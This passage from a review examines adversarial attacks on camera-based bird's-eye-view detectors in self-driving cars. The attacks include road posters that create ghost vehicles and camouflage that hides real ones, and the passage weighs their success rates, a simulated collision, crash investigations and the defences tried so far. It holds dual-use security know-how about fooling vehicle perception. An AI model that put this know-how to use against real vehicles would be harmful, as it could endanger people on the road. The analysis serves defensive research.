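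The 2025 poster was much more effective, with a success rate of over 80% against every detector. However, it used the same pattern in every scene, which makes it easy to recognise, and detectors trained on it were rarely fooled by it. Wang, He and colleagues accept a lower success rate in exchange for posters that blend into the road. As evidence that drivers would overlook the posters, they use a neural network to score how much a poster changes the image. AdvRoad changed the image less than the 2025 poster did (0.147 against 0.193 for BEVDet, where lower means less change), but this score doesn't directly test whether drivers would notice the posters.

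The results in the AdvRoad column are for posters that Wang, He and colleagues adjusted to each individual frame before testing them there. Without this adjustment, the posters succeeded in only 23.4% of attempts on BEVDet with a ResNet-50, less than the vehicle photograph's 30.4%. An attacker could prepare a real poster for a particular place, but not for the exact image that a passing car will record, so its digital success rate probably lies between 23.4% and 62.6%.

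The detectors also used a low confidence threshold of 0.1, so some ghosts may have been weak detections. The 2 m distance limit is generous too. With a limit of 0.5 m, the rate on the same BEVDet falls from 62.6% to 23.3% for AdvRoad, from 30.4% to 6.3% for the photograph, and to 0.8% for the random poster. Wang, He and colleagues defend the looser limit by arguing that a false obstacle anywhere near the poster can cause a dangerous reaction.

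For the physical test, they built a platform with one front camera and a lidar. They used the lidar only to label objects for training a detector on their own camera and surroundings. They then printed a poster and recorded it under five conditions that differed in the lighting and the state of the poster. The poster produced a ghost in 19.5% to 49.4% of cases, depending on the condition, and in 500 of 1,378 cases (36%) overall.

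This is evidence that a printed poster can produce ghosts in the physical world, but it is weaker than the digital test. Wang, He and colleagues report no physical test with a random poster or a vehicle photograph, so the 36% has no baseline. They trained the detector on their own recordings, which may have made it less reliable than one trained on all of nuScenes. They also used only one camera, so the test could not show whether a ghost survives when two views overlap. They did not test the poster in rain or at night, and they expect it to work poorly in those conditions because detectors already struggle to see real vehicles at night.

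Wang, He and colleagues note that a driving system would probably treat an object that appears in only one or two frames as sensor noise. They report how often a ghost appeared but not how many frames in a row it lasted. A 36% rate could mean that the detector reported a ghost continuously for about a third of an approach, or in scattered frames throughout.

### How much ordinary occlusion and resemblance explain

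A control shows how much of an attack's effect an ordinary object would have had in the same place. For each study with a suitable control, the share of the total effect that the control reproduces is

share = (score with control − unaltered score) / (score with attack − unaltered score)

The score is mAP for attacks that hide vehicles and success rate for posters. For posters, the unaltered score is the success rate without a poster.

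| Attack | Detector | Control | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adv3D* | BEVDet | ordinary car | 42% |
| SABER | BEVDet | grey object | 22% |
| SABER | BEVFormer | grey object | 11% |
| AdvRoad | BEVDet, ResNet-50 | random poster | 11% |
| AdvRoad | BEVDet, ResNet-50 | vehicle photo | 47% |
| AdvRoad | BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | vehicle photo | 92% |
| AdvRoad | BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | vehicle photo | 11% |

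For the attacks that hide vehicles, the control mainly measures occlusion. Occlusion causes a large share of the loss in *Adv3D*, which puts whole cars in front of the scene, so a score without the control would greatly overstate the pattern's effect. The share is small in SABER, whose objects are narrow and can themselves be hidden. Most of the loss in SABER comes from the surface pattern. When Li, Xiang and colleagues changed only the object's shape and kept it grey, BEVDet's mAP fell by about one point.

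SABER's control was a plain grey cylinder, so its results don't show whether any brightly patterned object would have done some of the damage. A control with a random pattern would have tested this. Wang, He and colleagues used random posters as a control for AdvRoad, and BEVFormer reported an object at a random poster no more often than with no poster. This suggests that an unusual pattern alone does little to BEVFormer, but AdvRoad and SABER use different objects and attacks.

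The vehicle photograph shows how often resemblance alone can cause a false detection. It contains no pattern designed to mislead a network, and placing it requires no knowledge of the detector, yet BEVDet4D with a ResNet-50 reported an object there in 45.1% of attempts. The detector responds to the car's appearance and fails to recognize that the image is flat. This is an ordinary failure of camera-only perception that a large advertisement might also cause.

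The photograph's success rate varies so much between detectors that no single figure describes how far resemblance to a car explains the false detections. BEVFormer with a ResNet-50 almost never reported an object at the photograph but did so at the AdvRoad poster in 44.5% of attempts. Because that poster looks like road surface to people, it must be exploiting something other than a visible likeness to a car. BEVDet4D with the same type of encoder reported an object at the poster only four percentage points more often than at the photograph. For that detector, the photograph is the more important finding because it shows that an attack doesn't need a specially designed poster.

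### Whether detectors rely too much on context

Li, Xiang and colleagues argue from SABER that detectors recognise vehicles partly from what usually appears near them, and that the altered object exploits these learned expectations. Their object doesn't touch the vehicle, and the grey cylinder accounts for what the object covers, so they attribute the remaining loss to this effect. As further evidence, they note that the pattern for BEVFormer came to resemble pedestrians. They suspect that gaps in the nuScenes data taught the model false associations. Gupta and Passerone repeat the claim in their survey.

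The experiment does support a weaker version of this conclusion. Whether a detector finds a vehicle depends on parts of the image outside the vehicle, and an attacker can make detection fail by choosing those parts, without altering the vehicle.

Learned expectations about what belongs beside a car are only one possible cause. An image encoder computes the features at each location from a wide area around it, so a strong pattern can disturb the features of a neighbouring vehicle whatever the pattern resembles. The disturbance can also spread through the BEV map, because later layers combine neighbouring cells. Li, Xiang and colleagues designed their object partly to disturb the whole map, so one would expect the disturbance to spread even in a detector that had learned no expectations about context.

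One of their physical examples fits this alternative somewhat better. When the printed cylinder was in the right-hand camera's view, BEVDet's prediction also changed in the left-hand view, where the cylinder was not visible. A disturbance could spread through the shared map to a car on the other side of the scene, while an expectation about what stands next to a car would not obviously affect it. This is only one example, and the camera took its pictures one after another, so it can't settle the matter.

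The pedestrian-like pattern is also ambiguous. Pedestrians stand beside parked cars in many nuScenes scenes, so a detector that lost cars whenever a pedestrian was near would score badly on the ordinary benchmark. The resemblance may mean only that BEVFormer's features respond strongly to shapes it has learned to detect, which makes such shapes useful for disturbing it.

Researchers could test the context claim with ordinary objects instead of designed ones. They could insert realistic pedestrians, cones and signs beside the same vehicles, with the same occlusion handling, and compare the drop in scores with the drop the grey cylinder caused. They could also place familiar objects where they rarely occur. If detectors do rely on learned expectations, unusual but harmless surroundings should lower their scores more than the grey cylinder does. SABER's control is slight evidence against the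 claim, since a grey cylinder beside a car is unusual and it lowered BEVFormer's mAP by less than two points.

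## What the attack studies show about cars on the road

Almost every result in the attack studies describes a detector's output, such as a lost vehicle, a ghost vehicle or a lower mAP. An attack causes a crash only if several other things also happen. The attacker must get an altered image or pattern to the detector, and a printed pattern must still work when the car's camera photographs it. The detector's error must then persist through tracking, in which the driving software links detections of the same object from one frame to the next. Finally, the planner must act on the error, and the driver, if there is one, must fail to correct it.

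| Link | Crash caused by a hidden vehicle | Crash caused by a ghost vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Access | attacker alters the images, the vehicle or something near it | attacker alters the images or the road surface |
| Sensor | pattern still works after printing, in real light | the same |
| Detector | reports nothing, or a box far from the vehicle | reports a vehicle on empty road |
| Tracking | vehicle stays lost until it is too late to brake | ghost lasts long enough to count as real |
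| Planner | keeps its speed or accelerates | brakes hard or swerves |
| Driver | does not brake in time | does not override the car in time |

Once the altered image or pattern is in place, the chance of a crash is a product:

P(crash) = P(detector errs) × P(error lasts) × P(planner acts on it) × P(driver does not correct it)

Each factor assumes the earlier steps have happened. The attack studies mostly estimate the first factor, using recorded or simulated images and a few small physical tests. None of the attack studies described so far tested a tracker, and one simulation covers the planner. The evidence about drivers comes from investigations of accidents that involved no attacker.

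### What the attacker has to control

To perturb pixels, an attacker must control the images between the camera and the detector. Gupta and Passerone include this interception, called a man-in-the-middle attack, among eight types of attack on vehicle vision, along with poisoning the training data and copying the model. An attacker with access to the camera stream could also blank the images or replay old ones, so a perturbation too faint to see mainly adds stealth.

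The clearest evidence that a BEV map adds a weakness comes from pixel attacks, which don't measure how often a car on the road would fail.

Lyu and colleagues assume that an attacker using a printed pattern can only cover a vehicle with it and has no access to the target's training data, network or cameras. Preparing the pattern is more demanding because the attacker needs full access to at least one BEV detector and also needs a simulator that gives the vehicle's exact position. Both are easy to get for research models. Lyu and colleagues assume only that an unknown target uses BEV features.

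Attacks on cameras also need cheaper equipment than attacks on lidar. Wang, He and colleagues note that altering lidar data usually takes laser equipment or an industrial 3D printer. They printed their road poster on inexpensive banner fabric. The printing changed some of the colours, but the poster still produced a ghost object in about a third of cases.

### Research detectors and their cameras

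Nearly all the detectors in these studies are open research models trained on nuScenes, whose scenes total about five and a half hours of driving. A carmaker can collect far more from its customers' cars. More varied data may make a detector harder to mislead, but these studies don't measure how much. Training clearly matters, since Lyu and colleagues' camouflage was much less effective against a BEVDet trained on rare classes more often. A production detector could therefore do better or worse than the research figures suggest.

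A detector also learns to judge distance from images with a particular focal length, so a model trained on nuScenes may place objects wrongly when the images come from a different camera. For this reason, Wang, He and colleagues had to train their own detector for the physical test. They therefore knew everything about the detector they attacked and chose where its training data was collected. Their physical result shows that a printed poster can fool a detector of this design, but not how well the same poster would work against a detector someone else trained for a different camera.

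Lyu and colleagues could use the published detectors unchanged because their rig copied the nuScenes cameras. The detectors were therefore tested only with the camera layout they had been trained on. Teslas with the company's third-generation computer have eight cameras, three of them facing forward, so a car ahead can appear in several images. Neither physical study shows how well a pattern would work against such a layout.

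### One simulated collision

The most direct attempt to connect a BEV attack to a crash is *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 workshop paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues. They worked entirely in the CARLA simulator, with seven combinations of route and weather and more than a hundred simulated vehicles and pedestrians. Their attacks put altered patches on objects in the camera images. For DAL, a fusion model that extends BEVDet, they also added the lidar returns of a specially shaped object. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 1.

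| Detector | Sensors | What the attack changes | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | cameras | nothing | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet | cameras | current frame | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D | cameras | latest frame only | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D | cameras | all frames | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL | cameras and lidar | camera frames | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DAL | cameras and lidar | camera frames and lidar | 0.00 | 0.00 |
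| BEVFormer | cameras | nothing | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BEVFormer | cameras | input altered using another detector | 0.07 | 0.03 |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, BEVDet4D kept some accuracy when its earlier frame was clean, and DAL did when its lidar data was clean. Both scored zero when the attack changed all of their input. The paper gives no unattacked scores for either model, so its table doesn't show how much accuracy they lost when the attack reached only part of their input.

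The scores for unaltered images are low. MonoDIS, a camera detector from 2019, reached 0.478 for cars on nuScenes, against 0.22 for BEVDet here. The comparison is loose because the data differ, but Lyu and colleagues' detectors also did badly in CARLA until they had some training on simulated images. Yang and colleagues describe no such training, so their detectors may already have been performing poorly before the attacks. Yang and colleagues also ran no test with a plain or random patch, which would have shown how much of the loss came from covering part of each object.

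The BEVFormer result suggests that the attack transfers between quite different designs, but the paper describes the test inconsistently. In the results section, the altered input comes from BEVDet4D and is tested on BEVFormer, while in the abstract it comes from DAL and is tested on the fusion model BEVFusion. The results table describes an attack on both cameras and lidar, although BEVFormer uses no lidar.

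For the driving test, Yang and colleagues placed two cars in a single lane. The front car travels at 8 m/s. The car behind accelerates to 16 m/s unless its detector finds an obstacle within 20 m, in which case it slows to match the obstacle's speed. The detector finds the front car when it is unaltered but misses it when it carries the altered patch and object, and the car behind then accelerates into it.

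The evidence for this sequence is a set of pictures from the simulator. Yang and colleagues do not report the number of runs, a collision rate or any run with a harmless patch on the same car. They also added the patch to the camera images after the simulator had produced them, so the simulator's lighting did not affect the patch.

The test used a simple planner to isolate the effect of the detector's errors. A planner that accelerates whenever the detector reports no obstacle will almost inevitably hit a vehicle that the detector keeps missing. The test shows that perception errors can cause a collision when no other system in the car checks for one. It provides little evidence about cars with safeguards such as a separate emergency-braking function, or about how often a real planner would make the same mistake.

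Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) describe the same experiment in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a report for a transport-security centre based at Clemson University. Their abstract mentions attacks that cause traffic congestion, but the only driving outcome in the report is the collision. They acknowledge that commercial systems run closed software that outsiders can't inspect, and that real roads vary more in weather, light and layout than the test data. They name Tesla Autopilot as a platform that uses BEV perception, while the workshop paper names Waymo, but neither study tested either company's software.

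### How long an error has to last

The speeds in the collision scene allow a rough estimate of how long the detector must keep missing the car ahead. Suppose the rear car is already travelling at 16 m/s when the gap is 20 m. It closes the gap at 8 m/s, so it would hit the front car after 2.5 seconds. The distance it needs to remove that speed difference is

distance = (speed difference)² / (2 × braking)

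With firm braking of 6 m/s², this distance is 64 / 12, or 5.3 m. The gap shrinks to that after about 1.8 seconds. If the detector recovered the front car before then and kept detecting it, the rear car could still avoid a crash, ignoring brake response time.

The labelled nuScenes frames come at two a second, so four of them fall within those 1.8 seconds. Lyu and colleagues' physical camouflage made BEVFormer-base lose 49.6% of the detections it had made with normal paint. If the detector missed the car at that rate independently in each frame, it would miss it in all four about 6% of the time. But neighbouring frames are far from independent, because the car looks nearly the same in each. If the misses came in long runs, the chance could be close to 50%. Lyu and colleagues photographed the car from 150 separate positions instead of recording continuous approaches, so their data don't show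 where in this range the true chance lies.

Some of those lost detections would also be harmless, because the test counts misplaced boxes as lost. The planner in the collision scene would still brake for a box in slightly the wrong place.

A tracker could reduce or worsen the effects of an attack. Trackers commonly keep an object for a short time after the detector loses it, which would cover brief gaps caused by an attack pattern. They also tend to require several detections before accepting a new object, which would filter out a flickering ghost object but could delay the response to a real car that is detected only intermittently.

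To create ghosts, Wang, He and colleagues placed digital posters 7 to 10 m from the car. A car driving at 10 m/s crosses that range in 0.3 seconds, during which a camera taking ten images a second records about three. If the driving system dismisses objects seen in only one or two images as noise, a poster that works in only some of the three might never trigger a response. The effect may begin farther away, but on KITTI they found that it weakened with distance because the poster filled fewer pixels. They write that a sudden obstacle within 10 m could trigger emergency braking, which is a reasonable prediction, but they did not connect the detector to a planner or a brake.

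### Planners that work from the map's features

The planner in the collision scene receives only a list of boxes. End-to-end models such as UniAD also pass map features to the planner, so an attack could affect planning in ways that detection scores don't measure. The model might still detect the car ahead while the disturbed features cause the planner to choose a bad path. Or the planner might avoid a car that the model no longer detects, because traces of it remain in the features. A fall in mAP doesn't show which would happen.

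Lyu and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble for end-to-end systems. Their camouflage targets the BEV features these systems use, and it harmed both detection and the marking of vehicles on a map. They did not test planning or the newer vision-language-action models, which turn images and language into driving decisions.

Researchers have attacked the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD while training them to resist altered images, but it is hard to tell how dangerous a change in a model's planned path would be on the road. In the nuScenes planning test, the recorded car never follows the plan, so the test can't show whether the model would correct a bad decision at the next frame or make it worse. The test can also make a planner look robust when it mostly continues the car's present motion, as the camera-free AD-MLP does. Such a planner would barely react to an attack on its cameras because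 it makes little use of them, and for the same reason it would barely react to a stopped lorry.

Measuring driving outcomes requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the car follows the plan and the cameras then capture the scene from its new position. Such a test would run many scenes with an altered pattern, a harmless pattern and no pattern, and compare the collision rates. None of the attack studies described so far did this for an end-to-end planner.

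### Production cars

None of these studies attacked a BEV system in a production car. The nearest attacks in Gupta and Passerone's survey target other functions or use different visual inputs. Sato and colleagues used a pattern resembling dirt on the road to mislead automated lane centring, a function found in many cars with partial automation, and the vehicle steered to the left. Another attack uses electronic displays to show fake pedestrians or vehicles and make a car brake. Lane centring has fewer steps between perception and control than obstacle avoidance, because steering follows almost directly from the software's estimate of where the lane lines are.

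Testing a production car would cover every stage of the system, including the tracker and the planner. But the tester would see only what the car did. If a pattern failed, it would be hard to tell without access to the software whether the camera, the detector or the tracker was the reason.

The official evidence about camera-only perception in production cars concerns accidental failures. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including one in November 2023 that killed a person.

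In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software meant to warn of a degraded view failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An attack that hid a vehicle with a printed pattern would aim to cause the same sequence of a missed vehicle and a crash. These crashes show that in a production car, the planner and the human supervisor can both fail to correct for a detector's failure.

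It's unclear how often such crashes happen, because NHTSA gives no crash rate per mile and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also doesn't describe the network inside FSD, so it's unclear whether a BEV map played any part in the crashes. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis, which also covers six more recent incidents.

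In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. NHTSA asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover to the driver. A car travelling at 25 m/s needs about 52 m and four seconds to stop with firm braking, on top of the driver's reaction time, so an alert just before impact comes too late for the driver to stop.

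NHTSA also asks for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Radar or lidar could supply a second measurement of the vehicle ahead when glare blinds a camera or a pattern fools the detector. In the case of a pattern, though, DAL's collapse shows that this helps only if the attacker leaves the other sensor alone.

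A ghost vehicle would probably make a car brake unexpectedly, a problem NHTSA has also investigated. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed its investigation in July 2026 because the cars had shown little hazard to drivers. This is a reason not to assume that every false alarm leads to a crash. But the investigation concerned accidental braking, and a poster that reliably fooled one type of detector could make car after car brake at the same spot, including places where the vehicle behind has little room to stop.

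## Defences and what they have achieved

Researchers have tried four main kinds of defence against these attacks: training the detector on altered images, repairing the bird's-eye-view map before the detection head uses it, adding a second sensor, and looking for suspicious input. Each kind has reduced the damage in at least one published test, but in most of those tests the attacker did not adapt to the defence. The results are therefore weak evidence about new attacks, though good evidence about known ones.

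### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adds altered images, with the correct answers, to a network's training data. Lyu and colleagues tried this against their own vehicle camouflage in the CARLA simulator. They made 500 samples showing the camouflaged Audi and used them to train their models further. The table gives average precision for the BEVFormer models and IoU for the other two.

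| Model | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after training | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99% |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44% |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26% |
| Cross View Transformer | 0.609 | 0.307 | 0.567 | 86% |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 0.509 | 0.253 | 0.614 | 141% |

BEVFormer-base recovered almost all of its lost performance, but BEVFormer-small recovered less than half, so a defence that works on one model won't necessarily work as well on a closely related one.

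The test used only the attack that the models had met in training. The training and test samples showed the same pattern on the same car and differed only in the camera set-up, so the models may simply have learned that this pattern marks a car. After the training, Lift-Splat-Shoot marked the camouflaged car more accurately than it had marked the normally painted one before, which fits this explanation, though additional simulated data could also explain the gain. Lyu and colleagues did not test the retrained models on the five older camouflages they had at hand. They also give no scores for normal paint after the training, so how the training affected performance on ordinary cars is unknown.

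Wang, He and colleagues used a similar defence against posters that create ghost vehicles. They added the posters to the training images and trained detectors with ResNet-50 encoders for two more passes over the data. This cut the success rate of the 2025 poster, which has one fixed pattern, from more than 80% to less than 2%, about the rate at which a detector reports an object there by chance. The AdvRoad posters still succeeded in about 20% of attempts, down from between 45% and 63%. AdvRoad can generate many different posters, so memorising one pattern doesn't protect a detector against it.

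### Retraining a whole driving model

Adversarial training is harder for an end-to-end driving model because the model has several connected parts. UniAD, for example, tracks objects, maps the road, predicts how others will move and which areas they will occupy, and plans a path. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) disturbed the input of every part during training, not only the camera images. They also kept adjusting the weight given to each part so that none dominated. One pass over the data took a day for UniAD, so they trained it for only three passes.

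The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took, over three seconds on nuScenes. Lower values are better. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks that researchers use as a standard test.

| Model | Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | none | 1.08 | 1.28 |
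| UniAD | PGD | 2.43 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 |
| VAD | none | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| VAD | PGD | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| VAD | AutoAttack | 1.35 | 1.24 |

For UniAD, the training reduced error under attack by about 0.7 m and increased error on unaltered images by 0.2 m. The trade-off was much worse for VAD, whose error on unaltered images rose by nearly half. The defended VAD planned worse without an attack than the undefended VAD did under PGD. Conventional adversarial training, which alters only the images, raised errors on unaltered images even more, to 1.38–1.46 m for UniAD and 1.14–1.28 m for VAD.

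It is also odd that the defended VAD model planned better under PGD than without any attack, so PGD was not a demanding test of the defence.

Zhang and colleagues tested their own defence harder than most, using kinds of attack that were not in its training and three more designed specifically against it. Under the most severe of the three, which targeted the planner, the defence cut UniAD's error by 3.49 m, or 58%, leaving an error of about 2.5 m. The three attacks disturb the model's internal parts while it runs, which nobody could do with a printed pattern, so they are best read as a stress test.

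They also ran the models in CARLA, where the simulated car follows the plan, and added one fixed noise pattern to its camera images. VAD's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other faults, fell from 37.7 to 25.6 under attack. With the defence it was 35.4 in the results table but 26.9 in the text, so the training recovered either about 80% or about 10% of the loss. The attack barely affected UniAD, whose score fell from 39.4 to 37.9 and was 38.9 with the defence. The paper gives no driving scores for the defended models without an attack.

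### Repairing the map from the previous one

Zhuo and colleagues leave the original detector unchanged and add a repair module, RESBev, between its map and its output stage. They chose to repair the map because this restored the most accuracy in their noise test on the original lift-splat, giving 31.6% IoU, compared with 16.4% for repairing the image features and 18.7% for the final output. Image features change a great deal as the car moves, and the final output has already lost most of the detail needed for a repair.

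Methods that combined the previous map with the damaged current one reached at most 22.3%. A network that ignored the current images and predicted the current map from past data reached 30.1%, so including the damaged features gave worse results than leaving them out.

RESBev therefore starts from a prediction. For each new frame, it works as follows:

1. The original detector builds its map from the current images, which an attack may have altered.
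2. A small network takes the previous repaired map and the car's movement since then, and predicts what the current map should look like.
3. An attention step compares the prediction with the current map and picks out the current features that agree with it.
4. RESBev adds these features to the prediction and passes the result to the detection head. It also keeps the result for the next frame.

The last two steps amount to

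repaired map = predicted map + α × attention(predicted map, current map)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the features. A value near 0 means that RESBev relies almost entirely on its prediction, and a higher value lets in more of the current images. Zhuo and colleagues trained the module on pairs of frames in which the current one was always damaged and the earlier one only sometimes, with the undamaged map as the correct answer.

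The table shows results under two pixel attacks, PGD and Carlini and Wagner (C&W). RESBev's training included PGD but not C&W. The first four rows give vehicle IoU and the last gives NDS, all in percent and averaged over three attack strengths.

| Model | Unaltered | PGD | PGD, repaired | C&W | C&W, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 33.0 | 9.2 | 31.5 | 8.8 | 30.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.7 | 11.4 | 30.6 |
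| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 7.7 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 31.2 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 18.7 | 38.9 | 17.6 | 39.7 |
| BEVFormer-base, detection | 51.8 | 28.2 | 50.2 | 22.8 | 49.9 |

The repair worked equally well against the attack used in training and the one left out. It also helped against snow, darkness, noise and dead cameras, none of which were used in training. It slightly improved BEVFormer-base on unaltered images, to 53.3%. BEVDiffuser, an earlier method that cleans up the map without predicting it from the past, raised BEVFormer-base only to 40.9% under PGD. The repair slows BEVFormer-base from 2.7 to 2.4 frames a second.

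Recovery was less complete for marking vehicles than for detection. SimpleBEV, another map-building model, regained only a little more than half of its normal IoU. The three models built on lift-splat all ended at about 31% IoU, although their normal scores range from 33% to 56%.

The repaired scores also hardly depend on how much damage the images have suffered. With one of six cameras blank, the repaired Lift-Splat-Shoot scored 28.4%, and with four blank it scored 28.3%. Blank images contain no information about the scene, so most of the information must come from earlier frames, which works well if those frames were clean. But Zhuo and colleagues also tested sequences of 50 frames in which every frame was damaged, and IoU under PGD fell only from 31.5% to 30.8%. The two results are hard to reconcile if the current images matter so little, and another group should repeat them.

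Relying on the past has a drawback, because a car that suddenly drives out from behind a lorry departs from the prediction just as a disturbance does. Zhuo and colleagues recognise that the prediction can't anticipate such a car, and they rely on the attention step to include it. They report no separate score for objects that have just appeared, although these are among the most important for braking.

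The attacks in this study change pixels. Zhuo and colleagues describe no attack aimed at the repair module, and they did not test printed patterns. A car wrapped in one looks much the same in every frame, so the previous map may already lack the car, and a prediction from that map would lack it too.

### A second sensor

Lidar gives the detector information that an attack on the images can't change. Zhu and colleagues attacked the camera images used by BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, and by the camera-only BEVFormer. A one-step attack at their largest budget, 8, lowered BEVFusion's NDS by 10.0 points and BEVFormer's by 30.6. BEVFusion still scored 61.4%, well above BEVFormer's score on unaltered images.

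A one-step attack probably understates the worst case. Zhuo and colleagues' PGD attacks, with budgets of at most 4, cut BEVFusion's NDS from 70.9% to 51.1%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested patches, again altering only the images. The scores below are NDS for patches covering 10% of each object.

| Detector | Sensors | No patch | New patch for every frame | Same patch through a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
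| BEVFormer | cameras | 47.9 | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| BEVFusion | cameras and lidar | 71.4 | 49.5 | 60.7 |
| TransFusion | cameras and lidar | 70.9 | 60.1 | 66.4 |

When attacked with a new patch for every frame, BEVFusion lost 58% of its mAP even though its lidar data was intact, while TransFusion lost 31%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models combine sensor data. TransFusion makes its first object proposals from lidar alone, while BEVFusion first merges camera and lidar features into one map, so disturbed image features can affect its initial proposals. Adding lidar helps most when the model can still find objects without the cameras.

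When Zhu and colleagues altered only the lidar points, TransFusion was weaker than BEVFusion, but when they altered both the points and the images, BEVFusion tended to do worse. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that coordinated changes to the points weakened current lidar detectors even for objects close to the car, and that training on denser lidar data didn't solve the problem. Cui and colleagues showed that a single altered object can affect the camera and lidar at once, and it suppressed detection in two fusion models.

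A model that drives the car can also depend heavily on its cameras despite having lidar, so intact lidar data doesn't guarantee safe driving. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked only the camera images of Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end models that use cameras and lidar, on a 1.1 km route in CARLA. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. This score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which each collision with a vehicle multiplies by 0.6. If the car finished the route, it would take nine such collisions to lose 99%, so some of the fall may come from cars that got stuck.

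### Filtering the images

A filter is meant to remove the disturbance before it affects the detector, so the detector does not need retraining. Lyu and colleagues tried three simple filters on BEVFormer-base, each at three strengths. The table gives average precision at the highest strength.

| Filter | Normal paint | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.191 |
| JPEG compression of the images | 0.620 | 0.113 |
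| Smoothing of the images | 0.612 | 0.283 |
| Smoothing of the map | 0.482 | 0.121 |

Only strong smoothing of the images made the camouflaged car easier to detect, and it recovered about a fifth of the loss. The other eight filter settings made the car harder to detect than it was with no filter. Filters like these remove fine detail, which may be why they do little against a pattern large enough to cover a car.

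Wang, He and colleagues tried a more targeted filter, training a small network to find posters in the image and blank them out before detection. On BEVDet with a ResNet-50, the filter cut the success rate of the 2025 poster from 91.0% to 19.7% and that of AdvRoad from 62.6% to 32.4%. They don't report how often it blanked out ordinary road markings or real vehicles, which would also be dangerous.

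### Checking whether outputs agree

Another approach leaves the images alone and raises an alarm when something about them doesn't fit together. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare two 2D networks that process the same image. One draws boxes around objects, and the other marks their outlines. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score works out to

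C = 2 × matches / (number of boxes + number of outlines)

If the first network finds 20 boxes, the second finds 16 outlines, and 12 of the boxes match outlines, the score is 24/36, or 0.67. If an attack makes the first network report 60 boxes, while the second finds 10 outlines and five match, the score drops to 10/70, or 0.14. The system flags any image whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

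Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 driving images. The chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. The check often worked even when an attack on one network also damaged the other, because the two made different mistakes.

But each attack targeted only one network of the pair. The main tests don't cover an attacker who knows about the check and tries to make both networks give the same wrong answer. The networks were also 2D models, so the results don't show how the check would work with a bird's-eye-view detector. False alarms are also a problem. At ten images a second, a camera produces 36,000 an hour, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

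Sahu and colleagues instead check for agreement across overlapping cameras and successive frames. Their detector learns from examples to recognise three kinds of camera attack: blur, electromagnetic interference and ghost objects added to the image. They do not consider attackers who adapt to the detector, because they argue that such attacks may take too much computation while a car is driving. This is reasonable for an attacker who has to alter the images in real time, but one who prints a pattern can do the calculations beforehand, and the printed object looks consistent from every camera and in every frame because it is physically present. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of systems that use a camera to follow a moving target, found that an attack designed with such checks in mind could get past them.

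### What a test on known attacks can show

A defence has to work against whatever the attacker tries next, so what matters is its score in the worst case. Testing it on n attacks gives only an upper limit:

worst-case score ≤ lowest score under attacks 1 to n

Further tests can lower this limit, but they can't show how far below it the worst case lies. The 2025 poster succeeded no more often than chance against the detectors retrained by Wang, He and colleagues, but AdvRoad still worked against them, so testing only on the 2025 poster would have missed the remaining weakness. Both attacks are posters that lie flat on the road, so a new attack doesn't have to be very different to succeed.

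The most informative tests let the attacker adapt to the defence. They also measure performance on unaltered images, because a defence that makes the detector worse in ordinary driving may reduce overall safety. Published tests vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Defence | Tested on attacks not used in training | Attack took the defence into account | Performance on unaltered images |
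|---|---|---|---|
| Training on camouflage | no | no | not reported |
| Training on posters | new posters of a known kind | not stated | not reported |
| Module-wise training | yes | yes | worse |
| RESBev | yes | none described | slightly better |
| Adding lidar | no attacks in training | yes | much better |

Adding lidar worked well against attacks that Zhu and colleagues calculated with full knowledge of each fusion model, including the lidar. No reported test of these defences has used printed patterns and a moving car.

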